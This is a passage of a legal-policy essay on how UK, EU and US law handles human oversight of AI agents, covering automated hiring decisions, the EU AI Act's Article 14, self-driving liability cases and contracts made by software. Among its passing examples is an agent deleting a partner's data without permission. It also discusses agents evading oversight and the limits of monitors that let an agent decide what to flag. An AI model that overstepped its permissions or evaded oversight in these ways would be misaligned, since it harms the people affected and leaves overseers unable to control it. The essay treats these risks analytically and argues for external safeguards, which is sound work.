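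UK law probably allows the company to let the agent reject applicants if the safeguards are in place. A rejected applicant who asks for a human review can expect an answer within a month, or within three months if the request is complex. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says the reviewer should have all the data the system used and consider any new evidence from the applicant.

The company could still face the stricter limits on sensitive data, because applicants mention illnesses to explain career gaps, or list work for a church or a union. If the agent takes any of this into account, the decision may rest partly on sensitive data. A conventional form can avoid asking about these things, but an agent that reads whole résumés and cover letters will come across them anyway.

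California normally lets people opt out of automated decisions of this importance, but it makes an exception for hiring. The company need not offer an opt-out if it uses the technology solely to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the technology works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The company must still tell applicants beforehand that it uses the technology, and explain on request how it reached a decision about them.

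Many employers may not realize they are in this position. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many of those using automated recruitment were likely relying on solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

### How long a reviewer would have

None of these laws sets a minimum time per case, but a reviewer who has to consider the relevant data needs enough time to read it.

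The 90-day run contains about 64 working days, so a full-time reviewer working seven hours a day would have about 448 hours. The scientist would have 12 hours if she gave an hour to each of her 12 weekly summaries and spent all of it on the applicants.

| Applicants during the run | Full-time reviewer, per applicant | Scientist, per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 54 minutes | 86 seconds |
| 5,000 | 5 minutes 23 seconds | 9 seconds |
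| 50,000 | 32 seconds | under 1 second |

One full-time person could properly review 500 applications, probably with time to spare. She might manage 5,000 if they were short. With 50,000, she could not read most of the résumés in the time available. If ten minutes were enough for a fair review, the company would need about 19 full-time reviewers, which would remove much of the benefit of using the agent.

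Companies often try to solve this by having the agent rank all applicants and a manager read only the top 50. The manager has a real role in choosing among those 50, but if 5,000 people applied, the agent has in effect rejected the other 4,950. A court following SCHUFA would have good reason to treat the ranking as the decision about the applicants the manager never read, because a low rank always leads to rejection.

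A better arrangement lets the agent advance candidates on its own but sends every proposed rejection to a person. This saves little work when most applicants fail, as they usually do. It also requires a reviewer willing to disagree with the agent, and studies of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking) suggest that this willingness is hard to sustain.

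### Reviewing samples or rules

Suppose the scientist instead reads a random 250 of the 5,000 applications before any rejections go out. She may meet the UK and California definitions for those 250, but she does not meet them for the other 4,750. In its draft, the ICO rejects spot checks because they leave some decisions unchecked.

Sampling is still a good way to check a system. If the scientist found no mistaken rejections among the 250, she could be about 95 percent confident that the agent's error rate was below 1.2 percent. (When a random sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by *n*.) A tired human might well do worse. But among 5,000 applicants, an error rate of 1.2 percent would mean 60 wrong rejections, and the sample wouldn't identify any of the people affected.

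The main argument for the case-by-case rule is that data protection law gives rights to individuals, and an applicant with an unusual career gains little if the agent handles only typical careers well. The argument against it is that a brief look at every file may protect applicants less than a serious audit of the whole system, while costing more. A company could do both, but under the current definitions only the review of individual cases keeps a decision from counting as solely automated.

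Reviewing the agent's rules runs into the same problem, with one exception. The ICO's draft says that a system makes no decision when it only applies a simple rule set by a human, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. If the scientist requires a chemistry degree and the software only checks whether applicants ticked that box on the form, she has arguably made the decision for every applicant herself, even if she reviews none of them.

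The exception is unlikely to cover most of what an agent does. If she tells it to reject applicants who seem unlikely to thrive in a small laboratory, the agent has to evaluate each applicant's history and predict how that person will behave. Even if she carefully approves the instruction in advance, the agent still makes the judgment about each applicant. The UK minister could make regulations that recognize some form of sampling or rule review as meaningful involvement, but would have to explain in them how a person can be involved in a decision about an application they have never seen.

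## The EU AI Act: oversight as a design requirement

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates the system that makes decisions about applicants, whereas data protection law covers each decision. The Act borrows its method from product safety law, so the "provider" (the company that puts a system on the market, usually its developer) must ensure that a high-risk system meets a list of requirements before selling it. One requirement is that people can oversee the system while it runs.

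### Which agents are high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product that needs outside assessment, such as certain medical devices, or a safety component of one (Annex I). It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, credit, policing and employment. The employment entry includes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates.

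The Act has no separate category for AI agents, so an agent's risk class depends on its intended use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one built on the same technology to summarize meeting notes is subject only to transparency duties.

Human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of an AI system as high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026). A tool that ranks applicants is high-risk even if recruiters can override every ranking. In data protection law, by contrast, enough human involvement takes a decision outside the rules on solely automated decisions.

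Under Article 6(3), a provider can claim an exemption for a system on the Annex III list if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has finished, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies. It will often be hard to keep an agent within these limits because it goes on to the next task. In one of the European Commission's examples, a tool that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications is exempt. If the tool also compares CVs with the description and recommends candidates, it is high-risk. A company cannot avoid this classification by splitting the work among several agents, because the Commission's draft treats linked agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together.

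General-purpose agents are harder to classify. DLA Piper (2026) reports that organizations regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk because they can be used for any purpose. Under the European Commission's draft, classification depends on how the provider presents the tool. If its instructions, contracts and advertising say it can be used for any purpose and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, it counts as high-risk. Ruling out hiring in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material shows the agent sorting résumés.

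If the provider did clearly exclude hiring, and a customer uses the agent for hiring anyway, Article 25 can make the customer the provider. The customer then has to meet the design requirements for a system it didn't design. The original provider normally has to help by supplying documentation and technical access. But under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, a provider doesn't have to help if it clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. A drug company that repurposes an office agent for hiring could therefore have to meet the design requirements without the original provider's documentation or technical access.

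### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". For an agent that runs continuously, that period includes nights and weekends. The oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

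The measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Either way, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to

- (a) understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions;
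- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret its output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar.

Item (b) is the weakest of these because it requires the provider to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but doesn't require anyone to show that overseers resist it. Item (e), which requires that overseers be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, is harder to meet for agents than for chatbots. A stopped chatbot produces no more text, but stopping an agent may leave a set of files partly moved or other agents it started still running, and in neither case has the system halted in a safe state.

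Article 14 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Article 14 doesn't specify a number of people or require approval before the deployer acts for any other use. Lawmakers therefore appear to have chosen not to require approval of each hiring decision.

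### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists separate duties for the company that uses the system. The company must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or rights even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also tell people when it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

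Article 26 leaves the company free to arrange its own staff and resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures.

The July amendments left Article 14 unchanged but weakened the more general training duty in Article 4. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. People who oversee high-risk systems still need the competence and training that Article 26 requires.

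### What the Act leaves open

Articles 14 and 26 don't specify how often an overseer must check an agent's work, how many agents one person may oversee, or how quickly that person must be able to react. McClune (2026) complains in an opinion column, *AI's human in the loop means you*, that nobody says exactly who the human in the loop is or how to do the job. Article 26 does list the qualities this person needs, but a chemist, a personnel manager and an outside contractor could all have them.

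In practice, much of the answer will come from the provider's instructions for use. Deployers must monitor a system on the basis of these instructions, so if they call for a daily review of rejections, a weekly review breaks the rules. Providers have conflicting incentives when they write the instructions. They can make an agent more attractive to buyers by requiring little oversight, but strict requirements make it easier to blame the buyer after an accident.

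The Act also doesn't specify where in a chain of agents oversight should take place. Suppose one agent reads the applications, a second scores them, a third writes the rejection letters and a fourth coordinates the others. A person could watch the coordinator, inspect each agent's output or read only the letters. Reading only the letters won't reveal where a mistake began, and inspecting each agent separately can miss problems that arise between them. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* gives the example of a stock market crash in which trading algorithms reacted to one another and temporarily erased nearly $1 trillion in market value within minutes, though no single system malfunctioned.

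The Commission's draft suggests part of an answer. If linked agents count as one system for classification, people presumably have to be able to oversee the whole system, so a stop button that halts only the coordinator would not be enough. This is an inference, because the draft covers only classification.

Dividing the work among companies further complicates oversight. One company may supply the model, another the agent and a third the tools it calls, while the overseer works for a fourth. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act assumes clearly separated roles and fairly stable risks after deployment, and that agents fit neither assumption well.

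### The timetable, the standard and the guidelines

These rules don't apply yet. Most of the high-risk requirements were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the July amendments delayed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, including hiring systems, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The European Union's reasons included late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

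Systems put on the market before a cut-off date don't have to meet the requirements unless their design changes significantly. This exemption should help the makers of stable products more than the makers of agents, who often replace the underlying model. Switching to a model with different abilities would very likely count as such a change, though nobody has ruled on this.

The most important standard for oversight is prEN 18229-1, a draft European standard that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal, the authorities presume that a provider who applies it meets the corresponding requirements. According to Nannini and colleagues, prEN 18229-1 was still a confidential working draft as of April 2026 and had not reached public consultation. The standards bodies were aiming to finish in the last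 quarter of 2026 and had agreed to shorten the procedure for six of the most delayed drafts. Nannini and colleagues think that any standard for Article 14 will have to deal with agents that carry out many steps alone. They also cite a report in which The Future Society, a policy institute, predicted that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

The European Commission's guidelines will not fill the gap soon. The draft guidelines on classification were open for comment until 23 July 2026 and will not be binding even when final. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on when a customer becomes a provider. Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the existing rules apply to agents but describes the Commission's regulatory thinking as "only preliminary".

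### External limits or supervision by exception

A person can override an output only if she sees it, and an agent produces most of its outputs as inputs to its own later steps. An agent screening a job applicant might turn a résumé into notes, the notes into a score and the score into a rejection, and a human may see only the rejection, or nothing at all. Nannini and colleagues call this an oversight gap. They also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, creates a risk that an agent will evade oversight. They favor limiting what an agent can do with controls outside the generative model.

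If nobody sees an agent's intermediate steps and the model may not restrain itself reliably, there is a good case that oversight has to work as an external constraint, such as software that checks each action before it takes effect. Nannini and colleagues give the example of an email agent whose task requires permission to read messages but not to send or delete them. Similarly, a hiring agent could be allowed to draft rejections but not to send them.

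Recital 73 in the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, supports this view. It calls for "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself", but only "where appropriate". Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties themselves.

The opposing argument is that no new theory of oversight is needed, because Article 14 already allows a simpler approach called supervision by exception, in which a person steps in only when something unusual happens. The overseer must be *able* to monitor, interpret and override, but Article 14 doesn't require her to do so at every step. The measures need only be proportionate, the deployer may organize them as it likes, and only biometric identification requires approval of each result. On this reading, a company can comply with sensible alerts and a competent person on call.

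This reading of the text seems right, but it leaves out who decides what counts as an exception. If the agent decides when to ask for help, supervision depends on the judgment of the system being supervised. An agent that wrongly considers a rejection routine will not flag it. Supervision by exception is therefore only as good as the external check that triggers it. Nannini and colleagues propose a version of such a check, in which software matches each proposed action to a category and combines this with live data, such as the model's confidence, to choose the kind of human oversight the action needs.

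How the measures should grow with an agent's autonomy remains in dispute. "Commensurate with" autonomy must mean that a more autonomous system needs stronger measures, so a company can't justify light supervision by saying that its agent works independently. But stronger measures need not mean more hours of human attention, because safeguards built into the system count as oversight measures under Article 14. Software alone isn't enough, since somebody still has to understand the system and be able to override it.

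Both approaches would miss some failures. Gardhouse and colleagues, who doubt that Article 14 suits systems meant to run largely without people, describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small shop. Over a month, Claude lost money by repeatedly selling metal cubes below cost and giving steep discounts to employees who asked. A single sale below cost might not have triggered an alert. Similarly, a hiring agent could slightly mark down every applicant from one college without any single rejection looking odd. To notice the pattern, the overseer needs statistics on all the applicants, which neither a spending limit nor a list of exceptions provides.

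### The rejected applicants

The agent in the laboratory example is high-risk when it rejects applicants. The exemption doesn't apply, because the agent evaluates people and its output determines what happens to them. The provider must meet Article 14. The developer is the provider if it sold the system as an agent for any task, but if it clearly excluded hiring, the drug company has probably become the provider.

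Assuming that the rules already applied, the features of the run would fare roughly as follows.

| Feature of the run | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody approves individual steps | Passes | Article 14 doesn't require approval of each hiring decision |
| The stop button | Uncertain | It must also halt any sub-agents and leave the process in a safe state |
| Limits written before the start | Uncertain | It depends on whether software enforces them |
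| The weekly summary, as a way of monitoring | Uncertain | The Act sets no frequency, but the provider's instructions may |
| The weekly summary, if it only counts rejections | Fails | The scientist can't interpret results or notice anomalies without reasons and patterns |
| Rejections that go out at once | Probably fail | She can't override them beforehand, and can reverse them only while the job is open |
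| The scientist as overseer | Uncertain | She has authority, but may have no training in hiring or in the agent's weaknesses |
| Awareness of automation bias | Fails unless someone provides for it | Nothing in the arrangement warns her about it |

The rejections are the most serious problem. If 5,000 people apply over the 90 days, each weekly summary covers about 390 of them, and the agent may have sent some of their rejections six days earlier. She could still write to an applicant and reopen the case, which arguably counts as reversing the output, but that is of little use once the company has hired somebody else.

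The company could fix much of this cheaply. It could remove the agent's permission to send rejections, hold each rejection until the scientist has read the summary, and have separate software pick out unusual applications and compare rejection rates between groups. It could also run the hiring agent separately from the one that screens molecules. The European Commission's draft leaves genuinely separable functions outside the high-risk class, but using a single agent for both jobs may make the molecule screening subject to the hiring rules too.

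With these changes, the company would have a reasonable case under Article 14, even if the scientist read only 40 of a week's 390 applications. The other 350 decisions would still be solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, so the company would need one of that article's exceptions for them.

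## Automated driving: how law treats a person who only supervises

The EU AI Act requires companies to assign people to oversee high-risk systems, but it doesn't settle how far those people are responsible for harm the systems cause. This question has come up more in traffic law. A car that steers itself makes many decisions a second, too many for anyone to approve individually, so the person in the driver's seat can only watch and take over. Such cars have killed people, and courts have had to decide who was responsible.

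Engineers distinguish driver assistance from automated driving. With driver assistance, the system steers and controls the speed, but the person must watch the road the whole time. With automated driving, the person can stop watching while the system is on. The person has different legal duties in each case.

### The British test

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* builds this distinction into a "self-driving test". A car passes if its designers meant it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously if its own equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The government assesses each car for particular places and conditions, so a car may pass for motorways but not for towns.

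Read literally, this definition would cover any assisted car whose driver has stopped paying attention. The government's *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024) avoids that result by explaining that an autonomous car drives without *needing* anyone to control or monitor it. A driver also can't gain legal protection by looking away, because the protection applies only to cars the government has authorized in advance.

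Under the Act, every authorized car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to pass the test. The authorization also specifies whether the car needs a person on board who can drive. The law firm Shakespeare Martineau quotes the government's examples: a motorway chauffeur system that drives only part of a journey and an airport shuttle bus that drives all of it. For journeys with no such person on board, the government can license a second company, the operator, to detect and respond to problems.

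A person who sits in an authorized car and could take control, but is not doing so, is the "user-in-charge". She commits no offence because of how the car drives. If it speeds or runs a red light, the Act treats this as a "traffic infraction" by the car, and the government can suspend or withdraw the authorization. The Act also allows compliance notices and monetary penalties against the companies.

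The Act removes the individual's criminal liability for the car's driving and mostly replaces it with regulation of the company, not with a conviction for the same offence. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief that applies the Act to AI agents, overstates the change when it describes the company as directly liable for driving offences.

### When the person must take over

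A car with a user-in-charge may have to issue a "transition demand" for her to take control within a set period. The Act requires the government to set rules, as far as reasonably practicable, so that she can perceive the demand and has enough time to prepare and respond. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime, alert her again when the period ends, and deal safely with the situation if she still hasn't taken over.

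Her immunity normally ends with that period, and it has several other limits.

| What happens | Is the user-in-charge protected from prosecution? |
|---|---|
| The car runs a red light while driving itself | Yes |
| It does so during the transition period | Yes |
| It does so after the period has ended | No, unless the car broke the rule on dealing safely with a person who doesn't respond |
| She takes over, and an offence results from something the car did just before | Yes, if she drives as well as a careful and competent driver would in that situation |
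| She is drunk or has no licence | No |
| She leaves the car parked illegally and walks away | No |
| She tampered with the car to use the system somewhere unauthorized | No |

If prosecutors charge her, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. In practice she would need the car's records to do this.

As of June 2026, most of this law had not come into force, including the sections on authorization, the user-in-charge and her immunity. The government must first set out the safety principles it will use to judge cars. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that these would come before it for approval in 2027. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of that year.

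Permits for automated passenger services have been available since 15 May 2026, but London's first robotaxi service didn't use them. Its cars, which the British company Wayve supplies to Uber, run under ordinary private hire licences that require a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee found in *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) that no fully autonomous passenger service had yet launched in Europe.

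### *Benavides v. Tesla*: a driver who looked away

The immunity therefore has no track record in court. The American cases involve cars that still needed a supervisor.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with the driver assistance system Autopilot switched on. Autopilot would have held the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and doing 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-shaped intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured. The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that the car had detected a stop sign, the edge of the road,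 a pedestrian and the Chevrolet. The car sounded no warning about any of them and did not use its emergency brakes.

McGee admitted he had not been looking. He agreed that spotting stop signs was his job, not the car's, and that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds' drive at that speed.

The evidence against Tesla concerned how it had let McGee use Autopilot before that evening. In three months of ownership, he had accumulated 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. Tesla warned drivers in its manual to use Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, only on highways and limited-access roads, but its software let them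 activate Autopilot on two-lane county roads like this one.

Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, but in June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom refused to end the case on that ground. She wrote that McGee's careless driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). She dismissed the claims of faulty manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, but let a jury consider whether the design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers.

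In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensation was about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing its total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant.

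Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The case is now before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending in July. The Chamber asked the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that the verdict would create a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of the same three states asked the court to throw out the verdict or, failing that, to cap punitive damages at three times the compensation, according to ifeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The cap would reduce punitive damages to about $128 million.

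One verdict under appeal is weak evidence of how American law will develop. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, an earlier jury found Tesla not liable; the driver in that case had been drinking. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that *Benavides* was the first of these cases with a third-party victim. Jurors may be less willing to let a company blame the driver when the person who died had not agreed to supervise the car.

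### Rafaela Vasquez: a supervisor by profession

Vasquez was a test driver for Uber. Her job was to sit behind the wheel of a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system, and to take over if necessary. On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". Riess and Sottile report in *Uber self-driving car test driver pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* that the National Transportation Safety Board found Vasquez had been watching television on her phone.

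Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, a felony. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). KTNV reports that under the plea agreement, the offence becomes a misdemeanor if she completes probation.

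Uber faced no criminal charges. An Arizona county attorney reviewed the case and concluded in March 2019 that there was no basis for prosecuting the company, which had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash. The only person convicted was the one whose job was to watch, a pattern critics call a "moral crumple zone".

### When responsibility moves

As long as the law requires a person to watch, she is responsible for the driving, even if the machine did all of it and she wasn't watching. Once the law no longer requires her to watch, a company becomes responsible for the driving. The British Act makes this transfer explicit.

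In *Benavides*, however, Tesla had to pay even though everyone agreed that the driver was supposed to watch. A supervisor's duty doesn't remove the company's, and a jury may hold a company partly responsible if it knows that people are failing to supervise its product and makes it easy for them to continue. Civil courts can divide responsibility this way, whereas the prosecutors in Arizona had to decide separately whether each possible defendant had committed a crime.

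It also matters who decides whether the person has to watch. In Britain the government will decide, after assessing the car. In *Benavides* the instruction to watch came largely from Tesla's own manual and on-screen messages. Tesla had also aired a commercial that said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", though there was no evidence that McGee had seen it. A company in that position can promise that its product works by itself and still insist after an accident that the customer was in charge. The British Act makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse drivers about whether it can legally drive itself, but that section isn't in force yet either. Related restrictions on marketing terms take effect on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*.

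### How far this carries over to software agents

Interface argues that liability for AI agents should follow control in much the same way. Its brief proposes five levels of autonomy. The user remains mostly liable at the lowest two levels, where they closely oversee narrow tasks. The developer bears more of the liability at the highest level, where the agent decides and acts with minimal human intervention.

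The principle is sensible, but the British scheme depends on things that agents don't have, one of which is a road code. Under the Act, a car commits an infraction if it does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it. That test might work when the laboratory agent rejects job applicants, since a human recruiter who discriminates also breaks the law. It doesn't help when the agent orders reagents at a mistaken price, because a person who does that has usually committed no offence.

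Agents also have no equivalent of authorization. The British government can test a car on a defined set of roads, but nobody could test a general-purpose agent on every task a customer might give it. Without authorization, there is no defined point at which the scientist may stop watching. The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are the nearest substitute, but even when a provider meets them, the deployer still has its own duties.

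The takeover rules fit better in one respect. A car at 62 miles per hour covers 91 feet every second, so its driver may have only moments to respond, but most office work can wait. An agent that finds a price suspicious can hold the order until Monday, and a law could require it to do so. But a transition demand has the same weakness as supervision by exception, and the agent that deleted the partner's data would probably not have issued one. A British user-in-charge who received no demand would keep her immunity, but no such statute protects the scientist.

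The scientist also decides more than a passenger in a self-driving car, who chooses little more than the destination. She wrote the agent's goal and its limits. This is a good reason not to copy the immunity given to the user of a self-driving car. If responsibility passed to the developer whenever an agent ran unattended, her company could carelessly give the agent permission to delete a partner's files and leave the developer responsible for the loss.

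The British rules for cars with no driver on board seem a better model. Under them, one company is responsible for what the vehicle is capable of, and another for detecting and handling problems during a journey. The developer of an agent could take the first role and the drug company the second. The drug company would then have to arrange monitoring that works at 3 a.m., instead of relying on one scientist happening to be looking.

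Until a legislature adopts something like this, the scientist's legal position is closer to that of McGee and Vasquez than to that of a user-in-charge, especially if the developer's terms tell customers to supervise the agent at all times. Her company might respond with arguments like those in *Benavides*. If the developer's records showed that customers routinely approved hundreds of actions without opening them, and the developer did nothing, the company could use those records against it, as McGee's 23 strikeouts were used against Tesla. A developer whose manual advises against letting the agent delete files, but whose software grants that permission by default, has done much the same thing as Tesla did when it let drivers use Autopilot on a county road.

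## Who answers for an agent's contracts and for the harm it does

Unlike a driver assistance system, an AI agent can make contracts as well as cause harm, and the law treats the two differently. The agent's contracts usually bind the company that deployed it, whether or not anyone was supervising it. When the agent causes harm, the company is usually liable only if it was careless, so courts have to ask how much supervision a careful company would have provided.

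### Contracts that no person reads

Most American states settled whether programs can make contracts long before anyone was selling AI agents, by adopting a model law, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999). Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, and New York has a similar statute. The Act covers "electronic agents", which are programs that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message "without review or action by an individual". Two such programs can make a contract with each other "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did.

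A contract normally requires each side to intend to make one. Under the Act's official comments, that intention comes from programming and using the machine, so a company shows it by setting up the program and letting it run. One of their examples is a computer that sends a purchase order whenever stock runs low. The order counts as the company's own act, just as if an employee had signed it.

A company that regretted a purchase might argue that an AI agent is different because it chose the product, the supplier and the price itself. The Act's drafters described an electronic agent as a tool with no will of its own, but they thought AI might one day let programs "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to adapt the definition if that happened. The argument still looks weak, because the definition depends on whether a person reviewed the transaction, not on how predictable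 the program was. Even before the Act, an appeals court in *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972) held an insurer to a policy that its computer had renewed.

The Act applies only if both sides agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer that agreement from how they behaved. It also leaves most of contract law unchanged, including the law of mistake.

### *Quoine v. B2C2*: whose knowledge counts

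A person who makes a mistake in a contract can sometimes get out of the contract if the other side knew about the mistake. That rule is hard to apply when software made the contract and nobody on either side knew about the mistake at the time. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020).

B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange using software programmed by a Mr Boonen. If the software found too few orders on the exchange to work out a sensible price, it offered to sell ether at a fallback price of 10 bitcoins per unit. On 19 April 2017, the exchange had almost no other orders because Quoine had failed to update some of its systems. Quoine's software then closed out several customers' positions and bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 noticed the next morning and wrote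 to Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine reversed the trades, although its terms made them irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

The majority held that the contracts were valid and that reversing them was a breach. Since no person had known about the trades, the judges looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the program until the software made the contract. They asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he was trying to exploit that. The trial judge had found that he chose the price to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. The majority also thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would behave, not about a term of the contract.

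Judge Jonathan Mance, who called computers "outworkers, not overlords", dissented. He would have asked what someone in Boonen's position would have thought had they known what was happening. Any trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and B2C2 did see it the next morning. Nobody else had yet relied on the trades, so Mance would have let Quoine undo them.

The majority has the stronger argument on certainty. The parties had chosen a way of trading that gave nobody a final chance to reject a trade, and a court that adds that chance afterwards takes away part of what they agreed to. Mance's test seems fairer for an isolated blunder, and it would be easier to apply to AI agents.

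The majority's test is hard to apply to agents because the judges confined it to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. Boonen had typed in the number 10, but nobody types in the prices that a language model offers. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count when such a system makes the contract. The developer may never have heard of the goods, and the deployer may have written nothing about their price. The majority partly answered this question by also counting the knowledge of the person running the program. Someone who learns of the other side's mistake and leaves the software running to profit from it can't use the programmer's ignorance as a defence.

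### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*: what a chatbot promises

In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia awarded Jake Moffatt $650.88 in damages because a chatbot on Air Canada's website had misinformed him about bereavement fares (CTV News, *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*). The chatbot told him he could claim the reduced fare after flying to his grandmother's funeral, but another page of the website said he couldn't. Air Canada refused the refund and argued, among other things, that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal described this as suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" and called the argument remarkable.

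The case is narrower than people often suggest when they cite it as proof that companies answer for whatever their AI says. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt needed the tribunal to find that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) points out that the airline offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked, and that a company that could show careful training and testing might have a defense. Sookman also relays a report that the chatbot wasn't built with AI. The tribunal's refusal to treat a company's software as separate from the company is the part of the decision most likely to last.

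### The mispriced reagents

In the laboratory example, suppose a bottle of reagent normally costs $400. The agent misplaces a decimal point and offers $4,000, and the supplier's software accepts at 2 a.m.

Under the American Act, the drug company has a contract. The Act protects a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's machine, if the machine gave her no chance to correct it, but here the machine made the error. Unless the two companies had agreed on a procedure for catching mistakes, the ordinary law of mistake applies. If only one party was mistaken, an American court may release it if the other side had reason to know of the mistake or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The court won't do so if the mistaken party bore the risk of the mistake, and a company that lets software spend its money without review has arguably accepted that risk.

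The *Quoine* majority's approach leads to much the same result. The supplier's programmers probably didn't write their software to exploit misplaced decimal points, so the drug company pays. Under Mance's approach, the company could probably cancel the contract, because any sales clerk would have queried a price ten times too high. At $460, the company would have to pay under either approach.

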